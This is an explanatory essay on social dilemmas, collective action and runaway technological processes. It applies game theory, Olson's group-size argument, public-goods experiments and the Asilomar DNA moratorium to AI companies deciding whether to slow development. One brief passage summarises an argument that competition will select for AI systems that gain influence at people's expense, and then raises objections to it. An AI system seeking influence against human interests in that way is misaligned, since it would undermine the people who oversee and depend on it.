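# Cooperation and Defection in a Runaway Technological Process: What Pays for Society and What Pays for One Actor

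## The claim and the terms it uses

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by making a certain choice, but when they all make it, they all end up worse off than they could be. Standard examples are fishing fleets that empty a shared sea and two states that arm against each other at great expense and end up no safer. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They say a member *cooperates* when it makes the choice that is better for the group if enough members make it, and *defects* when it puts its own advantage first.

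People now apply the terms "cooperation" and "defection" to technology. When several companies or countries are quickly developing a powerful technology, cooperation means going slower or taking more care, and defection means the opposite. A common claim is that everyone would be better off if all the developers cooperated, but that cooperating may not be the better choice for a single developer, because it could lose ground to one that defects.

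The first half of the claim looks almost true by definition, because cooperation is whatever serves the group when enough members do it. Whether going slower is the cooperative choice in a given case still has to be argued, and the answer can change over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks that slowing AI development made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time is now worth having. If he is right, slowing down is cooperation in 2026, though in 2023 it would have been a sacrifice that achieved almost nothing.

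The second half is harder to pin down, because "not for the individual" can mean several things. A small game helps to separate them.

### Two companies and four outcomes

Two companies, A and B, are each about to release a similar product. Each can either take care, meaning it spends extra months on testing, or rush. Neither sees the other's decision before making its own. The companies are the *players* of the game, and a *payoff* is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a player. The numbers below are private payoffs, which measure what an outcome is worth to one company alone, in profit, market position or anything else it wants for itself.

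If both companies take care, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1, because both products keep failing and customers lose confidence. If only one rushes, it takes the market and gets 5, while the careful company gets 0. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A gets 3 by taking care and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by rushing. A gets more by rushing in both cases. Game theorists call a choice *dominant* if it gives the actor more than any alternative, whatever the others do. B's payoffs are the same, so B rushes as well, and each company ends up with 1. Both companies rushing is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own. If either company alone switched to taking care, it would get 0 instead of 1.

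Yet both companies prefer 3 to 1, so a move from joint rushing to joint care would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The companies' reasoning leads them to joint rushing, the only one of the four outcomes that allows such a change. From any of the other three, one company can gain only if the other loses.

This game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for the game itself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950, at the RAND Corporation, they persuaded two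 colleagues to play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this did not make it irrational to defect in a game played only once. The dominance argument is about a single play, and repetition can change which choice is better.

In a single play, the argument requires only that each player know the order of its own payoffs. Payoffs of 500, 3, 1 and 0 would produce the same choices. Talking beforehand doesn't obviously help. The philosopher Philip Pettit points out in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* that each player could promise to cooperate and still gain by breaking the promise. A promise helps only if the players care about keeping their word, in which case it has changed the payoffs.

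Judging what is better for society also requires comparing totals. *Impartial value* is what an outcome is worth when everyone affected counts equally. Suppose for now that A and B are the only parties affected and that a point is worth the same to each (the dilemma itself doesn't require comparing one company's points with the other's). The total is then 6 if both take care, 5 if only one does, and 2 if both rush. If A switches to care while B rushes, A loses 1 and B gains 4. If A switches while B is taking care, A loses 2 and B gains 3. With these numbers, a company that switches to care raises the total whether or not the other takes care.

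Other prisoner's dilemmas lack this feature. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their order is the same, rushing is still dominant, and both companies still prefer joint care to joint rushing. But if both are rushing and one switches to care, it loses 3 and its rival gains 2, so the total drops from 4 to 3. Society therefore does best when both companies take care and worst when only one does.

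The general test, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the average of the highest and lowest payoffs lies between the payoffs for joint defection and joint cooperation. If it does, each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by its own. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2.5, which is between 1 and 3. For the altered game it is 1.5, which is below 2. This matters to any actor thinking about slowing down alone, because restraint by everyone can be better for society even when restraint by one actor is not.

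### What "not for the individual" can mean

Someone who says that cooperation is better for society and not for the individual might mean any of these:

- Cooperation lowers the actor's private payoff (the cost reading).
- Cooperation by this one actor leaves the outcome as it would have been anyway (the futility reading).
- The actor has no reason of any kind to cooperate (the no-reason reading).

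One of these readings can be true when others are false, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a company finds a fault in its product just before launch. A repair would take a month and lose the company ten million dollars in sales to a rival with a safe product. Without the repair, the fault will injure twenty customers, none of whom will ever trace the injury to the company. The repair lowers the company's private payoff, so the cost reading is true. The futility reading is false, because the repair prevents twenty injuries. The no-reason reading is false on almost any moral view, since the customers' safety is a reason to make the repair, even for someone who doubts that it settles the matter.

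The prisoner's dilemma also supports the cost reading and counts against the futility reading, because A's decision always changes B's payoff by 3 or 4 points. Anyone who thinks restraint is futile needs a different argument. Usually they argue either that the process is *runaway*, meaning that it continues in roughly the same way whatever any single participant does, or that somebody else will do whatever this actor declines to do. Those may be good arguments in particular cases, but the payoff table doesn't support them.

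The evidence that AI companies offer is mostly about what they lose by slowing down. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez describes how each week that a company waits gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure for this cost, and a company has some interest in presenting its caution as expensive. But even a large, well-documented loss would not show whether the pause made anyone safer, or whether OpenAI had good reason to pause.

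The no-reason reading follows from the cost reading only if we add that an actor's reasons come solely from its own payoff, and from the futility reading only if we add that they come solely from results. Many people reject both premises, including those who think a promise binds even when keeping it would not change the results. Pettit opens his paper by separating two of these issues. He asks whether wholly self-interested people would cooperate and then, if they would not, whether there might still be a reason why they should.

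If "payoff" covers everything an actor cares about, including other people and its own principles, the gap closes by definition. Pettit observes that it then scarcely makes sense to imagine the actor failing to maximise its payoff. The company that repairs the fault would be pursuing its payoff, and nobody could describe the repair as a sacrifice. Private payoff must therefore mean what the outcome is worth to the actor alone, so that we can sensibly ask whether there is reason to accept a loss.

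Unselfish actors can get into dilemmas too. Pettit imagines two prisoners who each care only about the other's sentence. The prosecutor changes the offer so that a confession by either man shortens the other's sentence, whatever the other does. Both confess out of kindness, and each serves three-quarters of the full term instead of the quarter he would have served if both had stayed silent. The dilemma arises because their goals differ, and Pettit thinks a shared goal would often remove it. Two companies could both sincerely want a technology to be safe and still have different goals in his sense, if each wants to be the one that builds it because it trusts itself more than its rival.

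### Workers, companies and states

The "individual" in the claim may be a person, a firm or a country. By holding back, a worker may lose a salary, shares or a career, a company may lose revenue and investors, and a state may lose security. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes in a research agenda on conflict and AI that arms races are among the best-known applications of the prisoner's dilemma to states. Both sides would gain if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up.

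The three also differ in how much influence they have. A company can often replace an engineer who leaves, but a state can stop every company on its territory at once. So the futility reading is probably most plausible for a worker and least plausible for a large state, though the cost reading might hold for all three.

Some of these actors are also part of others, so the same act can be cooperation within a group and defection between groups. An engineer who works through the weekend so that her team can release first is cooperating with her colleagues, who share in the success, but her effort is also part of her employer's defection in the race between companies. If she refuses because the product needs more testing, her colleagues may feel that she has let them down, although everyone would be better off if enough engineers did the same. Similarly, if Tucker's two prisoners are guilty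 and keep silent, they cooperate with each other, and the public may be worse off for it.

Disputes over slowing AI involve the same ambiguity. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They argue that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. To the employees, this is a request for cooperation at every level. Bradley Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) reports that two critics of the companies, White House AI adviser David Sacks and venture capitalist Bill Gurley, have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the companies could freeze the leaders' advantage in place. The deal would then be cooperation among the leading companies, but something closer to a cartel from a newcomer's point of view.

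The same argument applies between states. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to exclude China from the global governance of AI. Amodei rejects a complete halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He therefore sees a halt that looks like cooperation between companies as a dangerous concession to those states.

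None of these objections proves that a slowdown would be worse overall, since a deal can suit the leading companies and still raise impartial value. But they do show that "society" can't mean only the two players in the game. The newcomers, the customers and the people of other countries also count towards the total.

The people who run the leading AI companies now accept much of the first half of the claim but mostly act on the second. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. But Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, judged that the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma and did not want to slow down without some assurance about their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown a little restraint without that assurance. An Axios report in Ya Libnan's *AI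 leaders beg* (2026) describes OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's six-week delay before the first stage of training its next model, along with the companies' renewed requests for rules that would bind everyone.

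## Why a group can gain from cooperation that costs each member

Ten factories draw water from the same lake and discharge their waste into it. Any of them can install a filter at a cost of 4. Each filter makes the lake cleaner, which is worth 1 to every factory, including the one that installed it. Installing a filter is cooperation, and not installing one is defection.

If all ten factories install filters, each gets benefits of 10 and pays 4, for a net gain of 6. If none does, each gets 0. But if nine install filters and one doesn't, that one gets 9, because it gets nearly all the benefit and pays nothing. The table shows one factory's payoff for each choice.

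| Other factories with filters | Payoff with a filter | Payoff without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

A filter costs a factory 4 and brings it only 1, so each factory does better by 3 without one, whatever the others do. Defection is therefore dominant, and the factories end up with 0 each when they could have had 6.

More generally, suppose a group has N members, and each cooperative act costs the member who performs it c and gives b to every member, including the one who performs it. Defection is dominant if c is greater than b, the cooperator's own share of the benefit. Universal cooperation is better for everyone than universal defection if c is less than N × b, the total benefit. The group faces a dilemma when both conditions hold, as they do here, because c is 4, b is 1 and N × b is 10.

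Economists call this a linear public-goods game. The clean water is a *public good*, a benefit that reaches every member of the group, including those who did not pay for it. A factory that benefits from it without installing a filter is *free riding*. The game is linear because each filter adds the same amount, however many others there are. Some benefits arrive only once enough members contribute, which changes the calculation.

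Each filter adds 6 to the group's total, whatever the other factories do. A factory that acts alone therefore loses 3 but does some good, like the careful company in the two-company game. Cooperators can benefit even if some factories don't join. If five factories install filters, each of the five ends up with 1, which is better than the 0 they would get if nobody acted. But the other five get 5 each, and any cooperator could raise its own payoff from 1 to 4 by dropping out.

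### When the members share a harm

We could also start the example with a clean lake. A factory that removes its filter saves 4 and makes the water worse by 1 for all ten. The arithmetic is the same, but the defector now does damage instead of failing to help.

The best-known example of this form is Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons", about herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. The herdsmen therefore each keep adding animals until they have ruined the pasture.

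The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, noticed an error in these numbers. A total damage of 1 would only cancel the owner's gain, so a true dilemma requires damage greater than 1. In his corrected example, ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, but eleven weigh only 900 pounds each. The herdsman who adds the eleventh has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000. The other nine herdsmen lose 100 pounds each, and the total falls from 10,000 to 9,900.

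Suppose, going beyond Dawes's figures, that each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal. Once five herdsmen have added a bull, each of them has two 500-pound animals, the same total weight he started with, and each of the other five has half of what he started with. A sixth herdsman would still gain 300 pounds by adding a bull.

Self-interest does not always harm the group. Dawes contrasts Hardin's herdsmen with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who feed their customers because it pays them to. The difference is in what economists call *externalities*, the effects of a choice on people who did not agree to it. In Hardin's pasture these effects are harmful and outweigh the herdsman's gain, while in Smith's market they are beneficial. So whether companies competing to develop a technology are in a dilemma depends on how each company's haste affects the others and everyone else.

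Dawes calls a situation a "social dilemma" only if defection is dominant for each member and every member gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. With two players, both this definition and the many-player game that Dawes describes in *The Commons Dilemma Game* reduce to the prisoner's dilemma. As in the two-company game, applying the definition doesn't require comparing one member's payoffs with another's, such as deciding whether a driver's convenience is worth more than a cyclist's clean air.

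### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when individuals pursue their own interests, large groups will not pursue the interest their members share. He found that social scientists generally assumed that groups would.

Olson begins with a market of many small firms. All of them would like a higher price, and they could get it if they all produced less. But one firm's cutback is too small to move the price, so a firm that cuts back alone simply sells less at the same price. Lobbying the government to support the price would raise the same problem, because each firm would prefer the others to pay for it. Olson then generalises that whenever a group achieves a common goal, no member can feasibly be kept from the benefit, so achieving the goal means providing a public good for that group.

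Whether a member will provide the good alone depends on its share of the benefit. If the total benefit to the group is V, the cost is C, and the member's share is F, a member acting alone gains F × V and pays C. It comes out ahead only if F is greater than C divided by V. For a filter on the lake, C is 4 and V is 10, so a factory needs a share of more than 0.4, but each has 0.1. If one factory used enough water to receive half the benefit, it would install a filter out of self-interest.

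The group would probably still get too little of the good. Where a member can choose how much to provide, it stops when the next unit would cost more than its share of the benefit, even though the group would gain from more. The smaller members, who already enjoy more of the good than they would have bought for themselves, add nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He suggests it might help explain why large countries seem to bear disproportionate shares of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

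As a group grows, each member's share tends to shrink, and it becomes less likely that any one member or small subset will find the good worth its cost. A larger group also has to spend more on organising itself before it can get any of the good at all. Olson therefore distinguishes three kinds of group:

- In a *privileged* group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even at its own full expense.
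- In an *intermediate* group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether another is contributing.
- In a *latent* group, no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member.

He expects a privileged group to get some of the good. He thinks a latent group will get none unless something else, such as a penalty or a private reward, gives its members a reason to contribute. He makes no prediction for the intermediate group. If one member stops contributing, the others will notice the extra burden and may stop too. A member who foresees this might keep contributing, or might stop and hope that the others continue.

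Olson's most persuasive evidence is taxation. Patriotism is a powerful motive and almost everyone benefits from law and order, yet no major modern state has supported itself by voluntary contributions. His evidence about committees is weaker. He cites a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while the others had 14. But the bank's secretary explained that committees should be small when one expects action and larger when one wants a range of opinions, so the bank may have given the work that required action to its small committees.

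### Whether larger groups do worse

Olson concludes that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This could mean that a larger group gets less of the good, or that it falls further short of the amount that would be best for it. Most of the criticism concerns the first reading.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell think the effect of group size depends on whether the good costs more when more people share it. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) begins with a case that fits Olson's argument, in which members of a university department share computer terminals that cost $500 each. In a department of ten, where five terminals would be enough for everyone, buying one improves the buyer's own access by a tenth, so it is worth the money only to someone who values full access at more than $5,000. In a department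 of a hundred, the figure is $50,000.

Now suppose the department wants a connection to a computer network, for a fee that doesn't depend on the number of users. If one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee, the chance that a department of n people contains at least one such user is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten people, 60% for a hundred, and almost 100% for a thousand. The users who don't pay take nothing away from the one who does. Oliver and Marwell argue that few collective goods are like the terminals and that government policy is usually more like the connection, since lobbying for a law costs about the same however many people the law will help.

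Larger groups may even need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, the users of a computer centre want software that costs $125. If each person will give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If the amounts people will give follow a bell curve averaging $5, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can cover the cost. In a group of 10,000 it takes only 16, because a larger group has more very generous people.

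Olson anticipated part of this. He admits in a footnote that one member of a huge group might provide a good if it were cheap enough, but he considers such cases trivial in practice. He also points out that this member would provide far less than the best amount for the group, which rises as more people share the benefit. The network example doesn't refute that last point, since a thousand users together might want a much faster connection than any one of them would buy. So Olson seems wrong that larger groups generally get less, but he could still be right that they fall further short of the best amount.

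The political scientist John Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, is an early source for a compromise that many later writers adopted. On this view, a larger group will produce more of a purely public good and less of a good that its members have to divide. But the economists Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that even this compromise concedes too much to Olson. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each additional unit of effort costs a member more than the one before. If the cost rises more steeply than the square of effort, a larger group is more likely to win, even when the winners have to divide the whole prize.

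A simple example gives some of the intuition. If the burden of work is the square of the hours worked, one person who works ten hours bears a burden of 100, while ten people who work an hour each bear a total of 10. Each member of a large group gives only the first hours, which are the easiest to give up. Esteban and Ray expect this to matter most when people contribute time, because each additional hour is harder to give up. It matters less when they contribute money they can easily borrow. However, the result is about winning a contest against other groups, so it doesn't transfer directly to a case like the lake, where the factories have no opponent.

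Field evidence also doesn't settle whether small or large groups cooperate better. *Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that organise to guard their community forests. The medium-sized villages did much better than the small or large ones. The sample is small, so this is only modest evidence against a simple rule in either direction.

### What people do in experiments

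In the lake game, self-interested players would never install a filter. Dawes points out that real people often turn down the larger payoff. They vote and donate to public television, although they know their contribution will make a negligible difference. He concludes that we cannot predict from a payoff table alone that people will defect, because they may care about things the table leaves out.

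Economists test this with a version of the linear game. In the experiments reported in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994), each player received tokens in every round and divided them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. A token in the group account paid every member a fraction of a cent, called the *marginal per capita return*. If the return is 0.3, a player who gives a token to a group of ten loses 0.7 cents, while the group as a whole earns 3 cents. (For the filter, the return is 1 divided by 4, or 0.25.) Players maximise their own earnings by giving nothing. Everyone knew the game would last ten rounds, so self-interested players who expected the others to be self-interested too would give nothing in any round.

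People often contribute to a public good even when each of them would earn more by giving nothing. John Ledyard's *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (1995) reports that players typically give about half of what they could in the first round, with averages mostly between 40% and 60%. Contributions then fall as the game is repeated, although they usually don't reach zero by the last round.

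One explanation for falling contributions is that players are confused at first and gradually learn that giving nothing pays best. James Andreoni's *Why Free Ride?* (1988) suggests that this is not the full explanation. When Andreoni unexpectedly restarted the game after its final round, contributions rose again, which is hard to explain if players had simply learned to defect. Another explanation, which Ananish Chaudhuri supports in *Sustaining Cooperation in Laboratory Public Goods Experiments* (2011), is that many players are willing to give if others do. They start out hopeful, see some people giving less, and cut back. Both explanations are probably partly true. If the second is important, falling contributions reflect disappointment as well as selfishness.

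Isaac and colleagues also used the game to test Olson's claim about size, with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most of the students played for extra credit, worth at most three points on their final grade, and had days to make each decision. The groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible result than the groups of 4 and 10, which challenges even the claim that larger groups fall further short. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports similar experiments with groups of up to 100. Large groups provided the good much as small ones did, even though one person's contribution had almost no impact.

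These comparisons were designed to separate the effect of group size from the effect of the return on a contribution. With the return fixed at 0.3, a token earns 1.2 cents in total for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of a hundred. The giver loses the same amount in both groups, but the larger group gains 25 times as much, so anyone who cares about the total has more reason to give. In Isaac and Walker's earlier experiments, larger groups free rode more when the return fell as the group grew. Olson's worry about small shares therefore holds up better than his worry about large numbers. However, the students risked only a fraction of a grade point, so we can't infer from these experiments how much a company would give up when its market is at risk.

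### Five developers and five million polluters

If an act of restraint has a total benefit of 10, shared equally within a group, each of five large companies developing AI receives 2, while each of five million drivers polluting a city's air receives 0.000002. The drivers are a latent group. The companies are an intermediate group, or a privileged one if a single company would gain enough from caution to pay for it alone. In that case, the company with the most to lose from an accident might pay most of the cost of preventing one, and its smaller rivals would benefit without paying.

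A group of only five companies still faces the dilemma. A company that gives up 4 through restraint and gets back 2 does better to defect in a single round, and small groups of students were no better at cooperating than large ones. But in a group this small, the companies can notice and respond to one another, so Olson's argument no longer predicts failure. He adds that noticing depends on what members can find out. A company can see when a rival releases a product but may know very little about how thoroughly the rival tested it.

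Competition also puts the companies in a harder position than the factories on the lake. A factory without a filter doesn't take any clean water away from the others. But when firms restrict output to raise a price, Olson explains, a firm that refuses can expand its sales and take the gains from the rest. Such agreements therefore usually need every firm to take part, so each has a reason to hold out for better terms. Restraint in AI shares features of both cases. If it prevents an accident, all five companies benefit, including any that refused to slow down, but any customers a cautious company loses go to a rival.

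Drivers breathe the air they pollute, so they are a large part of the group that would gain from restraint, whereas the five companies are a tiny part of the group that an AI accident could harm. Suppose that each company loses 40 by delaying, and that each company's delay is worth 6 to every one of the five and 1,000 to everyone else. If all five delay, each loses 40 and gains 30. Rushing is then better for all five even when they decide together, so they have no dilemma among themselves. They would have one if each delay were worth 10 to every company, because each would then gain 50 and lose 40 if all five delayed. Five companies can probably reach an agreement far more easily than five million drivers can. Society would gain enormously from the delays in both cases, but the companies have a shared private reason to agree only in the second.

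## What makes a technological process runaway

Suppose ten laboratories are working on the same invention and will have it by 2040 if they all continue. If one of them stops and this delays the invention by two months, the process is runaway from that laboratory's point of view. The process isn't runaway if the delay is ten years because only that laboratory employs anyone who can solve the hardest problem.

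Whether a process is runaway depends on how much the expected outcome changes when one participant changes course and everyone else has had time to react. The answer varies with the participant, the outcome and the date. A laboratory that can't affect when the invention arrives may still decide how safe its own version is. A government with eight of the laboratories on its territory can delay the invention far more than any one of them could. A choice that would have mattered in 2030 may make no difference in 2039.

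A runaway process can be slow. Suburbs may spread gradually for fifty years whatever any one household does. A government's crash programme is fast, but it isn't runaway if the government can end it alone. People can also stop a runaway process by acting together. If all ten laboratories stop, nobody has the invention in 2040, although no single laboratory could have prevented it.

### Why one participant may change so little

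Competition is the most familiar reason a technological process becomes runaway. When a company cancels a project, its customers go elsewhere, and its rivals can hire its engineers and buy the computer chips it no longer needs. How much of the lost work the rivals make up depends on how they respond.

A technological process can also run away because some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this in a 1989 article, "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events". In a simple version, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A by 5 points and half prefer B by 5, and each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth 1 point more. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves back and forth by chance. But once A is 6 buyers ahead, even people who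 prefer B choose A, and from then on A's lead only grows, which economists call *lock-in*.

If the technologies are level, a buyer who chooses A instead of B raises A's chance of winning from 5/12 to 7/12, but the same choice has no effect when B is 20 ahead. Lock-in can also favour the worse technology, if the better one would have improved more with use. Economists disagree about how often this happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, for instance, found little evidence for the popular claim that the QWERTY keyboard beat a superior rival.

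Investment and institutions can also keep a technology going. The historian Thomas Hughes called this *technological momentum*, and one of his cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen at very high pressure. After the war it had expensive plants and engineers skilled in high-pressure chemistry, who applied it to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s IG Farben, which had absorbed BASF, had spent heavily on synthetic petrol that couldn't compete with cheap oil. In 1933 it accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. One engineer's objection would have made little difference, because so many jobs and so much capital depended on continuing.

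Hughes thought momentum could be resisted. American car makers had invested in large cars for decades, but in the 1970s fuel prices, foreign competition and new laws pushed them towards smaller, cleaner ones.

Unlike the other mechanisms, selection doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Suppose half of an industry's business belongs to careful companies that grow by 20% a year, and half to hasty ones that grow by 50%. After ten years the careful companies will have less than 10% of the business, even if no company has changed its policy.

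The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) that something like this explains the large-scale direction of technological history, because military and economic competition favours societies that adopt powerful technologies. Japan's restraint lasted only while the country was isolated from stronger rivals. Its rulers had restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853. The United States forced Japan to open to trade, and within 15 years a new government had taken power and begun to modernise the country.

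Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) generalises the argument. When competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who sacrifice it tend to prosper and the rest tend to disappear, until everyone left has given it up. Alexander lists things that hold this back, including spare resources and coordination. A company with patient investors, for example, can keep some scruples, at least for a while.

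Dan Hendrycks applies selection to AI systems themselves in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Evolution requires variation, traits that partly persist from one generation to the next, and some variants spreading more successfully than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, and that competition will favour systems that gain influence, even at people's expense. One objection is that evolution has also produced much cooperation, so selection need not favour selfishness. Selection is also weak when there are only a few companies and they rarely fail, as in AI at present. The argument seems stronger for many systems competing over a long period than for five companies over five years.

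### Early and late choices

A *Pólya urn* starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected final share is 1/2.

Adding one red ball before the first draw raises the expected final share of red balls to 2/3. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue. With probability 2/3 the next draw is red and the red share becomes 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it is blue and the red share becomes 1/2. The expected share after the draw is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as before it. Every later draw also leaves the expected share unchanged, so the expected final share equals the starting share.

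If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, an extra red one raises the expected share of red only from 1/2 to 51/101. That is an increase of about half a percentage point, compared with about 17 points in the small urn.

Both urns follow the same rule, so a single actor can have a large influence even when the systemic force is strong. The early ball matters because of that force. If a coin toss decided the colour of each new ball instead, the share of red would approach 1/2 whatever anyone had added at the start. People who want to change a self-reinforcing process therefore have reason to act early.

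Acting early doesn't guarantee the outcome. With two red balls and one blue, blue still ends up in the majority a quarter of the time. Real participants also can't count the balls, and they may not know whether the process is near its beginning or its end. A stage that looks late may turn out to be an early stage of something else, for example when a new design makes everyone start again.

### Whether technology is autonomous

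Some writers have gone further and described technology as a force that people merely serve. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods people adopt because they are the most efficient, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. He thought technique had become autonomous, because once people can calculate which method is most efficient, they have no real choice left to make.

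Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) is more cautious. Winner describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to fit the technical means they already have. An electricity company with too many power stations, for example, might encourage its customers to use more electricity. Winner also thinks societies drift, as each new technology brings consequences nobody intended.

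Critics reply that a close look at how a technology developed reveals people making decisions. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed this for the bicycle in 1984. What counted as a good bicycle depended on who was riding it. Young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders considered it dangerous. Designers tried many alternatives before the modern shape prevailed. Donald MacKenzie similarly argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles depended on which projects military and political groups managed to get funded, even though it looked like natural technical progress.

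These studies are persuasive about details, but it is hard to believe that different choices by a few designers would have left Europe without a practical bicycle by 1920. The historian Thomas Misa noticed in 1988 that authors who study long periods tend to find determinism, while those who study particular firms and inventors tend not to. Dafoe thinks both may be right at their own scale. Competition can make it nearly certain that armies will eventually get more accurate missiles without determining when they get them or who controls them. Ellul described a real pressure, but he mistakenly attributed it to technique as an actor in its own right, when it comes from people competing with one another.

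### Simultaneous inventions and deliberate restraint

The best evidence for runaway processes comes from inventions that two or more people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, someone else would probably have had a telephone very soon. In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries.

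Lists of simultaneous inventions exaggerate a little, because they sometimes count rather different devices as the same invention and leave out inventions that had only one inventor. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 264 apples have two or more people reaching for them, 368 have one, and 368 have none. Many discoveries can therefore be simultaneous even though many others depend, at least for a time, on one person. Even a perfect list would show only that inventors are replaceable when many people are trying, not that they couldn't all agree to stop.

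In 1974, some scientists did agree to stop. Three years earlier, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg consulted colleagues and put off the experiment.

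By 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria that many other laboratories could soon copy. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, the scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, he and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They asked only for caution in transferring animal genes.

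The letter had no legal force, but by Berg's later account scientists around the world respected it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the risk. The more dangerous experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the group still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and began to relax them about two years later.

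The pause lasted about seven months, covered only part of the field, and didn't stop the technology. In 1978 scientists working with Genentech made human insulin in bacteria. But the restraint changed how people worked. A Harvard group had to take its human insulin experiments to a high-security laboratory in England, while Genentech's partners avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells.

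So the arrival of genetic engineering may have been close to runaway, but its safety precautions were not. Individuals also influenced the outcome. Pollack's call came when very few people could do such experiments, and Berg's decision to listen gave him credibility when he later asked others to wait. The conditions were also unusually favourable to restraint, because the scientists mostly knew one another, depended on a few public funders and had little commercial money at stake. We shouldn't expect the same restraint from companies that stand to lose billions.

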